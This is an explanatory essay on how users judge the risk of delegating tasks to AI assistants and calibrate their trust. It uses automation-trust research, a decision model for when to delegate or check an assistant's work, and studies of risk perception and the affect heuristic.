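# Perceived Risk and Calibrated Trust in AI Assistants

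## Risk, trust and calibration

An AI assistant is a system that advises a user or carries out tasks for them. When it takes actions itself, such as sending an email or paying a bill, it is usually called an agent. Delegation means handing an assistant a task or one step of a task. People who delegate have to decide what to hand over, how closely to check the work and when to step in. Psychologists and engineers have studied how people make these decisions for decades. Most of their vocabulary is older than AI assistants and comes from research on managers and employees, and later on autopilots, factory controllers and self-driving cars.

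A user might ask an assistant to set an alarm for 6:30 and to repay a credit card from a current account. The assistant could make simple mistakes with either task, such as setting the alarm for the evening instead of the morning, paying the card's minimum instead of the full balance, or drawing on an account with too little money in it. The tasks differ mainly in their stakes, meaning how much the user loses if the task goes wrong. A missed alarm means the user gets up late, while a botched repayment can lead to interest, a late fee and an overdraft charge.

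### Actual and perceived risk

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving-simulator study, take their definition of risk from ISO 12100, an international standard on machine safety: the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, so that

actual risk = probability that the assistant fails × loss if it does.

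As an invented example, suppose the assistant gets 5 in 100 alarms wrong, costing the user about $10 each time, and 2 in 100 card payments wrong, costing $400 each time. The risk is 0.05 × $10, or 50 cents, per alarm and 0.02 × $400, or $8, per payment. A payment is therefore sixteen times as risky as an alarm, even though the assistant gets payments wrong less often.

*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* defines the risk of using automation as the share of tasks that fail while the automation is on, and compares it with the same share for manual control. This measure ignores how severe each failure is, so it makes the alarm the riskier task, which is hard to reconcile with what most people mean by risk. But it does account for the alternative to automation, which multiplying probability by severity leaves out. A user who mistypes 4 payments in 100 is safer with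 an assistant that gets 2 in 100 wrong, and any threshold for delegating has to start from that comparison.

The user knows none of these numbers and relies instead on perceived risk, which is their own judgement of how likely a failure is and how much it would hurt. Researchers usually measure it on a rating scale. *The Interplay between Human and Machine Agency* (2017), a paper on networks of people and machines, notes that perceived risk may well differ from actual risk, and that it is perceived risk that affects behaviour. The user can misjudge either the probability or the loss. Someone who has never paid an overdraft charge may underrate the loss, while someone who read a news story yesterday about an agent emptying a bank account may overrate the probability. If both mark "4 out of 7" on a questionnaire, the same answer reflects quite different judgements.

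*The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* (Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker, 2022) distinguishes situational risk from relational risk. Situational risk comes from the task and its setting. Paying a credit card bill, for example, is consequential whoever does it. Relational risk is the risk of relying on a particular assistant to do the task. Two users can agree that card payments are serious but perceive different relational risks, because one has watched the assistant pay twenty bills correctly and the other installed it an hour ago. Reviewing what they describe as limited research, Stuck and colleagues report that perceived situational risk affects how people behave towards automation, and that perceived relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust. The relationship with trust is perhaps less impressive than it sounds, because asking people how risky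 it is to rely on a system is close to asking how far they trust it.

The distinction between relational and situational risk holds up when researchers use it, though the two overlap. *No Risk No Trust* (2019) reports two experiments on highly automated driving. The researchers first built nine driving scenarios and found that participants graded the risk by the type of traffic and by whether vehicles behaved abnormally. They then varied the riskiness of the situation and what participants read beforehand about the car's reliability. Perceived relational risk was lowest when people had read that the system was highly reliable and when the driving situation was easy. A few sentences of introduction could therefore change how risky it seemed to rely on the car, but so could the driving situation, which in principle belongs to situational risk.

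### Why definitions of trust include risk

People need to trust an assistant only when something can go wrong. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which was about colleagues and bosses, gives the definition that most later work starts from. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so without a possible loss there may be cooperation or a good forecast, but not trust. The definition also requires an identifiable other party, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather.

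Mayer and colleagues had in mind a party whom people perceive as acting with volition, so their account fits a software assistant awkwardly. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) extended the idea to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or automation, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The uncertainty matters as much as the vulnerability, because a user who could fully predict how the assistant would handle the payment would not need to trust it. Applied to an AI assistant, trust is the user's expectation that it will do the task properly when something is at stake.

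Mayer and colleagues base trust between people on ability, integrity and benevolence, meaning whether the other person can do the job, keeps to acceptable principles and wishes you well. Lee and See use rough counterparts for automation, which are performance (what it does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). When an assistant pays a card bill, performance is its record with earlier bills, process is the way it picks an account and an amount, and purpose is whether its makers meant it to handle money at all. A user who knows the purpose but has never seen the performance is trusting largely on faith. Lee and See point out that people often begin with automation this way, since they can learn what it is for before they have seen how well it works.

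Both sets of researchers also say that trust is specific to a task. Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" needs to be completed with "trust them to do what?" An employee who does excellent technical analysis may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Similarly, an assistant that has set a hundred alarms correctly has given only weak evidence that it will handle card payments well.

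There is less agreement on how perceived risk relates to trust. The 1995 model treats them as separate. Perceived risk consists of a person's beliefs about possible gains and losses, apart from their beliefs about the other party, and the person goes ahead if their trust exceeds that risk. Stuck and colleagues would call this situational risk, while relational risk becomes mostly part of trust itself. Lee and See also list perceived risk and trust as separate influences, among several, on the intention to rely. *The Interplay between Human and Machine Agency*, by contrast, proposes that perceived risk lowers trust directly, while acknowledging earlier findings that trust changed how risky people thought a situation was. A survey in which people who see more risk report less trust is consistent with all of these accounts, so distinguishing them requires changing the risk and measuring the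 effect on trust.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting the assistant's output or letting it act. Mayer and colleagues explain the difference in terms of risk, since a person who is willing to take a chance is not exposed until they take it. For example, a user who would be happy to let the assistant pay their card bill risks nothing until they let it do so.

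Trust and delegation often go together, but either can occur without the other. A user may trust an assistant completely with alarms but set one by hand because the clock app is already open. The same user may have doubts about the assistant handling money but let it make a payment that is due at midnight because they are about to board a plane. If the bank promises to refund any payment an assistant gets wrong, the user may delegate every bill without trusting the assistant any more than before. Mayer and colleagues describe a workplace version of this last case, in which an employee cooperates with a colleague they do not trust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any damage.

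Research on automation also finds gaps between trust and behavior. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence, the effort of switching the automation on and lack of time among the factors that affect whether people use a system they trust. In one study they review, a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew, where they were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one. Ebinger and colleagues cite several driving studies in which people who trusted the automation less watched it more, and others that did not find this correlation.

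Many papers use the word "trust" for both trust and reliance, which can mislead readers. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a review of trust in people, automation and AI, describes both questionnaires and behavioural measures, such as how often people agree with a system, how quickly they decide and whether they delegate. The behavioural measures are based on the assumption that people who trust a system follow it more and oversee it less. That is fair on average, but not for the traveller at the boarding gate. An experiment that counts accepted recommendations measures reliance, even if the paper's title uses the word "trust".

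Reliance also comes in degrees. A user can let the assistant prepare the payment and check the amount before it goes out, or watch the whole process and stop, correct or replace the assistant's work partway through, which is called a takeover. Both options expose the user to less risk than leaving the assistant unsupervised.

### Calibration

Trust is calibrated when it is high where the assistant is reliable and low where it is not. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, and distrust as trust that falls short of them. The corresponding errors in behaviour are over-reliance, which means accepting the assistant's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give an expensive example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned,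 and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

With the invented figures from earlier, a user who accepts all 100 card payments without checking over-relies twice, and a user who refuses all 100 under-relies 98 times. A single bad acceptance does not prove bad judgement, though, because a user whose trust is perfectly calibrated at 98% will still accept the occasional wrong payment unless they check every one. Lee and See accept that it can be appropriate to rely on imperfect automation knowing that some outcomes will be bad.

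Calibrated trust tracks the assistant's reliability, whereas risk also depends on the size of the possible loss. The user in the example should trust the assistant slightly more with the payment than with the alarm, but should still check the payment more carefully because the possible loss is larger. A user who concludes that the assistant is probably bad at payments because the payment is serious is treating the stakes as evidence about the assistant.

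Average trust can also be about right and still be of little use, so Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. A user who rates their trust at 5 out of 7 for an assistant that is right 60% of the time, and at 5.2 for one that is right 99% of the time, has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. A user whose trust is specific trusts an assistant to different degrees with alarms and payments, and trusts it less with payments on the day an update breaks that feature.

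General-purpose assistants make it difficult for people to match their trust to each task, because every task happens in one window. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 participants, who used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images. The AI's accuracy was set separately for each task, and on every trial participants either accepted its output or acted on their own. Their beliefs about the AI partly carried over between tasks. Participants who finished one task with an estimate of its accuracy 10 percentage points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but at roughly half the speed prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of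 evidence. Their decisions to delegate depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI was, rather than on how it had actually performed.

Some carry-over of trust between tasks is justified. A person who knows nothing about an assistant's travel planning might reasonably take its grammar as a hint of its general quality. But when accuracy differs between tasks and people are slow to adjust their trust, a run of successfully set alarms can lead them to trust the assistant with a card payment more than its accuracy warrants.

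Correction is even slower when a user has stopped delegating. Lee and See observe that people can often judge automation without relying on it if it supplies information, but if it carries out actions, they can judge it only by letting it act. A user who never lets the assistant pay a bill won't find out that it would have paid 98 in 100 correctly. Distrust of an agent can therefore persist because the user sees no evidence against it.

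### Layers of trust

Users also start with different levels of trust. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed 127 experiments and sorted the sources of trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the setting and the person's mood or tiredness. Learned trust comes from a system's reputation and from using it. The user with the credit card might at the same time be wary of machines in general, relaxed this evening, and impressed by a year of correct alarms.

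The layers help explain results that otherwise look contradictory. *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?*, a brain-imaging study, found that perceived risk was higher towards the end of a trial, yet reported trust rose afterwards. The researchers suggest that their questionnaire measured dispositional and learned trust, which could grow as participants got used to the car and saw it handle a hazard successfully. It might be reasonable to trust a system more after it handles a frightening situation well.

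### What perceived risk follows

It is still unclear what users are responding to when they call a task risky, as two driving experiments show. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) gave participants different risk information about an automated car before they experienced it with and without errors. Errors raised perceived risk, but the group given low-risk information tended to report less risk than the others whether or not the car made errors, so part of the rating reflected what people had heard in advance. Ebinger and colleagues had 40 people drive under low and then high risk. Under high risk, the drivers reported lower trust, monitored more and took over more often. The high-risk drive combined heavy rain, money that participants thought they could lose, and a car that swerved slightly towards the lane marking. The results therefore don't separate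 the drivers' response to the stakes (the money) from their response to evidence about the automation (the swerving).

A user's sense of risk may follow the assistant's real failures, the size of the possible loss, or neither, and the difference matters a lot for the user with the alarm and the credit card. If it follows failures, unease is a reason to doubt the assistant, and the user in this invented example should feel more uneasy about the alarm. If it follows the possible loss, unease is a good reason to check the payment, but it doesn't indicate whether the assistant got the payment wrong. If it mostly follows headlines, introductory text or mood, it may be a poor guide to both the failures and the loss.

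## How risk should affect the decision to delegate

A user who knew exactly how reliable the assistant was and how much harm a mistake would do could calculate which tasks to delegate. Real users don't know these things, but we can still compare their behaviour with that calculation, which also shows what their sense of risk would have to track to be useful.

### The delegation threshold

Count doing the task oneself as 0. If the user delegates the task and the assistant gets it right, the user saves B, which is mostly time and bother. If the assistant gets it wrong, the user loses L. The assistant succeeds with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p, so on average delegating is worth

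pB − (1 − p)L.

This is greater than 0, and delegating therefore pays, when

p > L / (L + B).

The right-hand side is the delegation threshold. If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the assistant has to be right more than half the time. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, it has to be right more than 99% of the time. Higher stakes raise the reliability the assistant needs without making it less reliable.

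The condition comes from work on trust between people. *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James, 2001) credits it to the sociologist James Coleman's *Foundations of social theory* (1990), but Coleman had already set it out in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay in a 1981/82 yearbook. He expressed it in terms of odds: a person should place trust when P/(1 − P) is greater than L/G, where P is the chance that the other party proves trustworthy and G is the gain if they do. Rearranging this gives the threshold above.

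Coleman describes a Norwegian shipowner who phoned the London bank Hambros because a shipyard in Amsterdam was holding his ship and he needed £200,000 within half an hour. The manager arranged the money without a contract. He knew what the bank could lose, but had only a vague idea of the future business it might gain. If that business was worth £10,000 (an invented figure), he needed to be more than 95% sure that the shipowner would repay.

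Coleman adds that people look for information to move their estimate of P well away from the critical point. The same information can therefore be valuable for one task and useless for another. Learning that an assistant is right 97% of the time rather than 93% would reverse the decision at a threshold of 95% but would make no difference at a threshold of 50%.

### Adding a check

James complains that Coleman's model ends when someone declines to trust, so it has no alternative to trusting. In his own model, an employer who doesn't trust a worker can pay to monitor them, and catches shirking with some probability. The user of an AI assistant can similarly review a payment before it goes out. But monitoring also makes James's workers less likely to shirk, whereas reviewing a payment the assistant has already drafted helps only if the user spots a mistake.

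Suppose a check costs c and catches an error with probability d. A caught error returns the user to 0, because they then do the task by hand. Delegating with a check is worth

pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c.

The check prevents an average loss of (1 − p)dL, so delegating with a check beats delegating without one when (1 − p)dL is greater than c. It must also beat doing the task by hand, so the whole expression must be above 0.

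To see the effect of stakes alone, suppose the assistant is equally reliable at setting alarms and paying card bills, with p = 0.95 for both. Let B = 2, c = 0.5 and d = 0.9, in any units. A failed alarm causes a loss of 2 and a failed payment a loss of 198, so the delegation thresholds are 50% and 99%, respectively.

| Task | By hand | Delegate unchecked | Delegate with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
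| Alarm (L = 2, d = 0.9) | 0 | 1.80 | 1.39 |
| Payment (L = 198, d = 0.9) | 0 | −8.00 | 0.41 |
| Payment with plausible-looking errors (L = 198, d = 0.5) | 0 | −8.00 | −3.55 |

The user should let the assistant set the alarm unchecked, since a check would cost 0.50 to prevent an average loss of 0.09. For the payment, the same check prevents an average loss of 8.91, which makes delegating slightly worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. But if the errors look plausible and the user catches only half of them, the user should pay the bill by hand, even though delegating with a check is still better than delegating without one.

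The user's trust is 95% in all three rows, but the right behaviour is different in each. An observer who saw the user accept the alarm without checking it, check one payment and refuse to delegate the other might wrongly conclude that trust had fallen. Some formal models of trust can't represent a change in behaviour that comes from risk alone. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes one by Gao and Lee in which the preference for automation equals trust minus self-confidence, with no separate term for the size of the loss.

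With these figures, unchecked delegation is best when L is below about 11, checking is best from there to 280, and doing the task by hand is best above that. If d falls to 0.5, checking is best only between 20 and 56. So when checks miss many errors, checking is best for only a narrow range of tasks.

Setting the user's own attempt at 0 assumes, too favorably, that the user makes no mistakes. Someone who mistypes 4 payments in 100, at a cost of 198 each time, loses an average of 7.92 per payment. That is about as bad as delegating unchecked, and worse than delegating with even the poor check.

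In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who chooses how much to delegate to an AI and how much effort to put into checking. The worker and the AI each have their own success rate. They prove that the worker's best choice is always to work by hand, to delegate without checking, or to delegate and check. The switch between these can be abrupt because the gain from delegating is proportional to the amount delegated, so it is best to delegate either everything or nothing. Two workers with almost the same skill at checking can therefore behave quite differently. The switch becomes gradual if the drawbacks of delegating grow steeply with the amount delegated. A user who suddenly stops using an assistant may have lowered their estimate of it only slightly.

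### How good the check is

The payment example depends heavily on d. With the other figures fixed, checked delegation beats paying by hand only if the user catches at least 86% of errors, and some evidence suggests that people catch far fewer.

Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with records of one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without an AI's output. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. Working alone, the clinician was right in 44.7% of cases, compared with 39.5% with the AI and 36.8% for the AI alone. The researchers infer from these figures that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. This estimate is low, but it depends on the model's assumptions and on very little data, since the gap between 36.8% and 39.5% is a single case. The clinician spent about a third less time per case with the AI.

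*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. When participants read the standard log of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. In the model, the interface lowered c and left d about the same. The extra confidence could lead to losses, because a user who believes that d is 0.9 when it is really 0.5 will expect to gain 0.41 on each payment but lose 3.55.

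Checking can also take too much effort to be worthwhile. In an interview study reported in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), one participant said of having to check an agent's every step that "I'd rather do it myself". In the example, doing the task yourself is the right choice once c exceeds 1.9, the average saving from delegating, even if the check catches every error. Zhou and colleagues then built a system that computes when to ask the user for confirmation.

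In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long a user should spend checking an assistant's work, assuming that each extra minute is less likely than the last to turn up an error. In his example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to fix, but missing it wastes 600 minutes later. Checking is then not worth the time if the assistant makes errors in fewer than about 0.85% of tasks. Above that rate, a user who checks for the optimal time lets errors through in 0.85% of tasks, however often the assistant makes them. A more accurate assistant in this range saves the user time because its work needs less checking, but it doesn't reduce the number of errors that slip through.

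Lijo also calculates how much time users lose by misjudging how often the assistant makes errors. If errors are frequent enough to be well worth checking for, a user who thinks the assistant errs a tenth as often as it does appears to save 12 minutes or more per task, but loses about 33 minutes once the time lost to missed errors is counted. A user who thinks it errs ten times more often than it does loses only about 7 minutes. The figures depend on his assumptions about how searching works, but he proves that overtrust never leads to more checking or fewer missed errors, whatever the shape of the search. Under these assumptions, it is better to trust the assistant too little than too much. The comparison leaves out users who distrust an assistant so much that they never delegate, and so lose whatever it would have saved them.

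### When a risk rating is informative

The model gives two quantities that a user's sense of risk could usefully follow. One is p, which calibrated trust should match. The other is (1 − p)L, the actual risk, which determines how much the user can expect to lose by delegating unchecked and how much a check is worth. This gives a test for any rating of perceived risk:

- It informs trust if it varies with p, rising as the assistant becomes less reliable.
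- It informs reliance if it varies with (1 − p)L, rising as the expected loss grows.
- It distorts if it varies with neither.

A rating can pass the part of the test about expected loss, (1 − p)L, and fail the part about p, the assistant's chance of getting the task right. In the earlier dollar example, the assistant got fewer payments wrong than alarms, but each wrong payment cost far more. A user who rates the payment as riskier is right about the expected loss. It would be a mistake to conclude from that rating that the assistant is worse at payments.

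A researcher can apply the test by changing one thing at a time. If the rating rises when the assistant makes more errors and the stakes stay fixed, it follows both p and (1 − p)L. If it rises when only the possible loss grows, it follows (1 − p)L. If it moves when neither has changed, for instance because of a vivid news story or a more alarming typeface, it is distorted to that extent. An introduction that describes the assistant as reliable is harder to classify, because the description is evidence about p only if it is true. The test also measures changes in ratings rather than their level, so a user who rates every task two points too high could pass it and still check too much.

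Questionnaires often fail to separate these quantities. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, separate them better than most. They call delegation a bet and divide risk into uncertainty (how likely errors are), impact (how bad they would be) and accountability (whether someone must answer for them). They collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks and found that how much of a task people wanted an AI to do correlated with trust in the machine's ability, but had no significant correlation with any of the three components of risk.

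This may mean that risk doesn't matter to people who delegate, but the survey's wording allows another explanation. Its statement about uncertainty was that a complex or unpredictable environment was likely to make the task fail, which could be true whoever does it. If the user is as likely to fail as the assistant, neither the task's difficulty nor its stakes are a reason for the user to keep it. A useful question about risk has to be about a particular assistant doing a particular task.

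### Whether stakes bear on belief

By this test, a fall in trust is a mistake if nothing has changed except that the stakes are higher. Some philosophers would object. The traditional view in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justification, is that whether a belief is justified depends only on matters connected with its truth, such as the believer's evidence. Jason Stanley argued in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) that whether someone knows something can also depend on what is at stake for them. Some defenders of this view, called pragmatic encroachment, extend it to justified belief.

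Fantl and McGrath (2014), in *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know*, imagine a museum visitor who reads on a placard that an old three-masted ship is still seaworthy. They say the visitor knows this. But a shipowner with only the placard as evidence would not be justified in sending hundreds of emigrants to sea in the ship. Fantl and McGrath think that if you know something, you know it well enough to act on it. So on their view, the shipowner doesn't know what the visitor knows, even though they have the same evidence.

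Their main argument for this is that the alternative sounds absurd. If the shipowner could know that the ship was seaworthy and still be wrong to send it out, he should be able to weigh the fact that it is seaworthy against the serious risk that it isn't. Nobody reasons like this, because someone who takes the risk seriously has stopped treating the ship's seaworthiness as a fact.

Baron Reed, replying to Fantl and McGrath in the same volume, argues that stakes change only what you should do. He imagines a psychological study in which he gets a jelly bean for correctly saying when Julius Caesar was born and a horrible electric shock for getting it wrong. He remembers that it was 100 BC and still tells himself that he knows, but he keeps quiet because answering would be foolish. Reed then adds a second game, played at the same time with the same question, in which he gets $1,000 for a right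 answer and a gentle slap for a wrong one. He should answer in the second game and stay silent in the first. If knowledge always justified acting, he would both know and not know when Caesar was born.

Users of assistants can easily end up in this position, for example if an assistant copies one account number into both a private note and a payment form. It would be odd to say the user is justified in believing the number is correct in the note but not in the form. Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, admit that their view has counterintuitive consequences and say they accept it reluctantly. They claim only that in some pairs of cases, a difference in stakes determines whether a person knows something, while the strength of the person's position, including their evidence, stays fixed. They deny that higher stakes always make it harder to know something.

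That last condition matters for trust ratings because it means neither side thinks higher stakes make the assistant more likely to fail. Both sides can therefore agree that users' ratings of how likely the assistant is to get the payment right shouldn't depend on the amount, but that their willingness to let the payment go through unchecked should.

They disagree about statements in between, such as "I can count on the assistant to get this right". On Fantl and McGrath's view, a user could reasonably agree with this for a $5 payment and disagree for a $5,000 one. On Reed's view, the evidence is equally good in both cases, so a user who stops believing the statement at $5,000 has made a mistake, unless they now mean something stricter by "count on". Reed allows for this because he thinks "know" has several strengths and speakers usually mean whichever is useful at the time. So a trust rating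 that falls as the stakes rise may be reasonable on either view, but it still misleads anyone who reads it as an estimate of p.

Experiments on how ordinary people talk about knowledge give mixed results. *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2019) found that people in several cultures noticed differences in stakes, but these didn't affect whether they said someone knew something. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (Porter, Barr and colleagues, 2025) covered 17 populations across 11 countries. Stakes had no detectable effect when people judged whether someone with a given amount of evidence knew something. Stakes did have an effect when people said how much evidence that person would need in order to know it, although they might have been thinking about how much the person would need in order to act. If the same pattern holds for assistants, users will ask for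 more checks as the stakes rise without lowering their trust, as they should under the model.

*The Stakes Effect* (Shurakov, 2025) describes a method that yielded contrary evidence. Dinges and Zakkou asked participants to imagine saying that they knew a bank would be open the next day, then gave them more information and asked whether they stood by the claim. Only 9.8% withdrew it when they learned nothing relevant, compared with 48% when they learned that a lot depended on the claim being right and 96.1% when they got evidence against it. Shurakov replicated the effect of stakes in a study with 600 participants. Similarly, a user who says they trust an assistant and then notices the size of the payment might take back what they said, even though they have learned nothing new about the assistant.

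### What the model leaves out

The threshold treats a 5% chance of losing 198 as being as bad as a certain loss of 9.9. Coleman says his condition is for someone with no aversion to risk, but most people have some. A user with $250 in the bank might reasonably prefer the small certain loss.

An experiment by Bohnet and Zeckhauser, which Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) describe, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Participants could keep $10 or gamble on getting either $15 or $8. They stood to gain $5 or lose $2, so the break-even threshold was a 2/7, or 29%, chance of winning. On average, participants wanted at least a 37% chance when the outcome depended on a lottery, and 54% when it depended on whether another person proved trustworthy. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attributed the gap to betrayal aversion, a dislike of being let down by someone, though a later study only partly replicated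 the result. Whether people feel betrayed by software is an open question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* cites Katherine Hawley's argument that betrayal is the wrong thing to feel about a shelf that gives way. If users regard an assistant as being like a shelf, they should demand odds closer to those for the lottery.

Blame can raise or lower L. Lubars and Tan mention that people may delegate partly to share responsibility, in which case the user loses less from the assistant's mistake than from the same mistake made by hand. But the loss can be greater if a manager is angrier about an unread AI payment than about an honest typing error. The person who decides whether to check is also often not the one who bears the loss. Suppose a wrong payment means a loss of 2 for an employee, in embarrassment, and 198 for their firm. The employee's best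 choice is to delegate without checking, as with the alarm, and the firm loses 9.9 on average each time.

Huang and colleagues show that such employees can do worse work with AI than without it, even if they are perfectly rational and know exactly how good the AI is. A better AI can make this worse, because people who are bad at checking may then stop doing the work by hand. Slightly better checking skills can also make it worse, if they improve enough that the employee wants to delegate but not enough to protect the firm.

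Finally, the user has to estimate p. If the user is indifferent to risk and making a single decision, uncertainty about p makes no difference, so a user who thinks 90% and 100% are equally likely should act as if p were 95%. The uncertainty matters over a series of tasks, because the user learns about the assistant from each check. A model with a fixed p leaves this out and so undervalues early checks.

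Learning enough to delegate can take a long time when the stakes are high. Under the standard statistical rule Lijo uses, a user needs to check about 3/q tasks in a row and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is at most q. The exact version of the rule requires five correct alarms, since the assistant needs to be right only half the time for the alarm, and 299 correct payments, since it needs to be right 99% of the time for the payment. A user who pays two bills a month would need more than twelve years to check that many, and the record would count only if no update changed the assistant in the meantime.

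## Why perceived risk departs from actual risk

Few users will check hundreds of an assistant's payments before deciding how risky it is. They judge it much sooner, by how frightening a mistake would be, how much they like the product, how familiar it is and whether they feel in control. Any of these can partly reflect the assistant's reliability or the possible loss. But they can also change when reliability and the possible loss have not, which makes the user's sense of risk misleading.

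### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s, psychologists began asking people to rate hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on characteristics such as how new, controllable and deadly they seemed. Paul Slovic reviewed this work in *Perception of risk* (1987) and plotted 81 hazards on two dimensions that captured much of the variation in the ratings. One is dread, which combines a perceived lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The other is unknown risk, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects.

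Laypeople's overall ratings of risk closely followed dread, while experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths per year. A group of college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Slovic thought that laypeople sometimes lack information but also care about things a death toll leaves out, such as whether the victims chose to take the risk.

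People's dread of an AI assistant's mistakes depends partly on the size of the possible loss, so it is a reasonable prompt to check the work. But it is a poor guide to how often the loss occurs. Suppose an agent that pays credit card bills empties a $2,000 account once in 10,000 payments, and once in 20 payments it pays the minimum instead of the full balance, which costs $30 in interest. On average, the emptied accounts cost 20 cents per payment and the minimum payments cost $1.50. Most people would worry more about the emptied account. Someone who couldn't afford to lose $2,000 has good reason to give that loss more weight than its 20-cent average, but a user who watches only for emptied accounts will miss the mistake that costs more on average.

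Unease about the unknown is reasonable when it leads people to check a new assistant more often, because they learn the most from early checks. Slovic observed that a small accident in a poorly understood system can cause more alarm than a large one in a familiar system, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. This reaction also makes sense for assistants, since one wrong payment in the first week should lower a user's estimate of reliability more than one after 300 correct payments. A strong reaction makes less sense if the user learned of the error from the news, because journalists pick striking failures and rarely know how many payments went through without trouble.

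These studies suggest that people's ratings of "risk" can reflect several things besides probability and loss. However, the studies averaged many people's ratings of hazards to society, so they don't show how one person judges the risk of a single payment.

### Liking, risk and benefit

People also tend to judge things they see as risky as less beneficial. *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that this link was robust and depended on how people evaluated the activity or technology overall. People who liked something tended to rate its risks as low and its benefits as high.

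In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from a general good or bad feeling about it, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. They argued that actual risk and benefit should, if anything, be positively correlated, since societies tend to ban activities that are dangerous and useless. However, the negative correlation between people's ratings could also arise without the affect heuristic, if people weighed risks against benefits and reported the net result whether they were asked about risk or benefit.

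To test this, Finucane and colleagues had 54 psychology students in Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and cigarettes. Twenty-eight of the students had 5.2 seconds per item, shown on an on-screen clock, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit. Weighing pros and cons takes time, so if people were relying on a feeling, hurrying them should strengthen the negative correlation between their risk and benefit ratings.

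Time pressure strengthened the negative correlation between perceived risk and benefit, though how clearly depends on the measure. For each item, the researchers correlated risk and benefit ratings across students. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and 19 of the 23 items had a more strongly negative correlation under time pressure. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. The researchers also correlated each student's own ratings across items, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their ratings were extreme. Those correlations averaged −0.45 and −0.33, a difference that only approached statistical significance. The hurried students weren't much faster, taking about 101 seconds for all the risk ratings compared with 127 for the others. Time pressure may have worked partly by making them tense,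 which Finucane and colleagues also expected to increase reliance on feelings.

Their other experiment is better evidence of causation. They asked 213 students in Oregon to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading short texts about either the risks or the benefits. After a text about nuclear power's good safety record, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale. The benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the students had read nothing new about benefits. But the texts changed the rating they were aimed at in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases and against the prediction in 23%.

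In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship. However, telling people a technology had few benefits didn't change how risky they thought it was. In the original experiment, the only two results that went against the prediction also came from texts about low benefits.

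It is sometimes right to infer from an assistant's high benefit that its risk is low. A more reliable assistant saves more time on average and causes fewer losses, so hearing that it does good work is evidence of both high benefit and low risk. But hearing that it is fast, or that it can handle every bill at once, is evidence only of benefit. Some of the most convenient features also raise the risk. An agent with access to all of a user's accounts can save more trouble than one with access to a single account, but it can also lose more money. A user who judges risk by how much they like the agent overall will tend to feel safer with the broader access.

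### Familiarity and control

Familiarity is a good guide to risk if the user would have noticed any failures. Suppose a user has let an assistant make 60 card payments and seen nothing go wrong. If they would have noticed every error, they can be 95% confident that the assistant gets no more than about 5% of payments wrong. If they would have noticed only half of the errors, that limit rises to about 10%. If nobody has checked the statements, the user has become used to the assistant without learning how often it makes errors.

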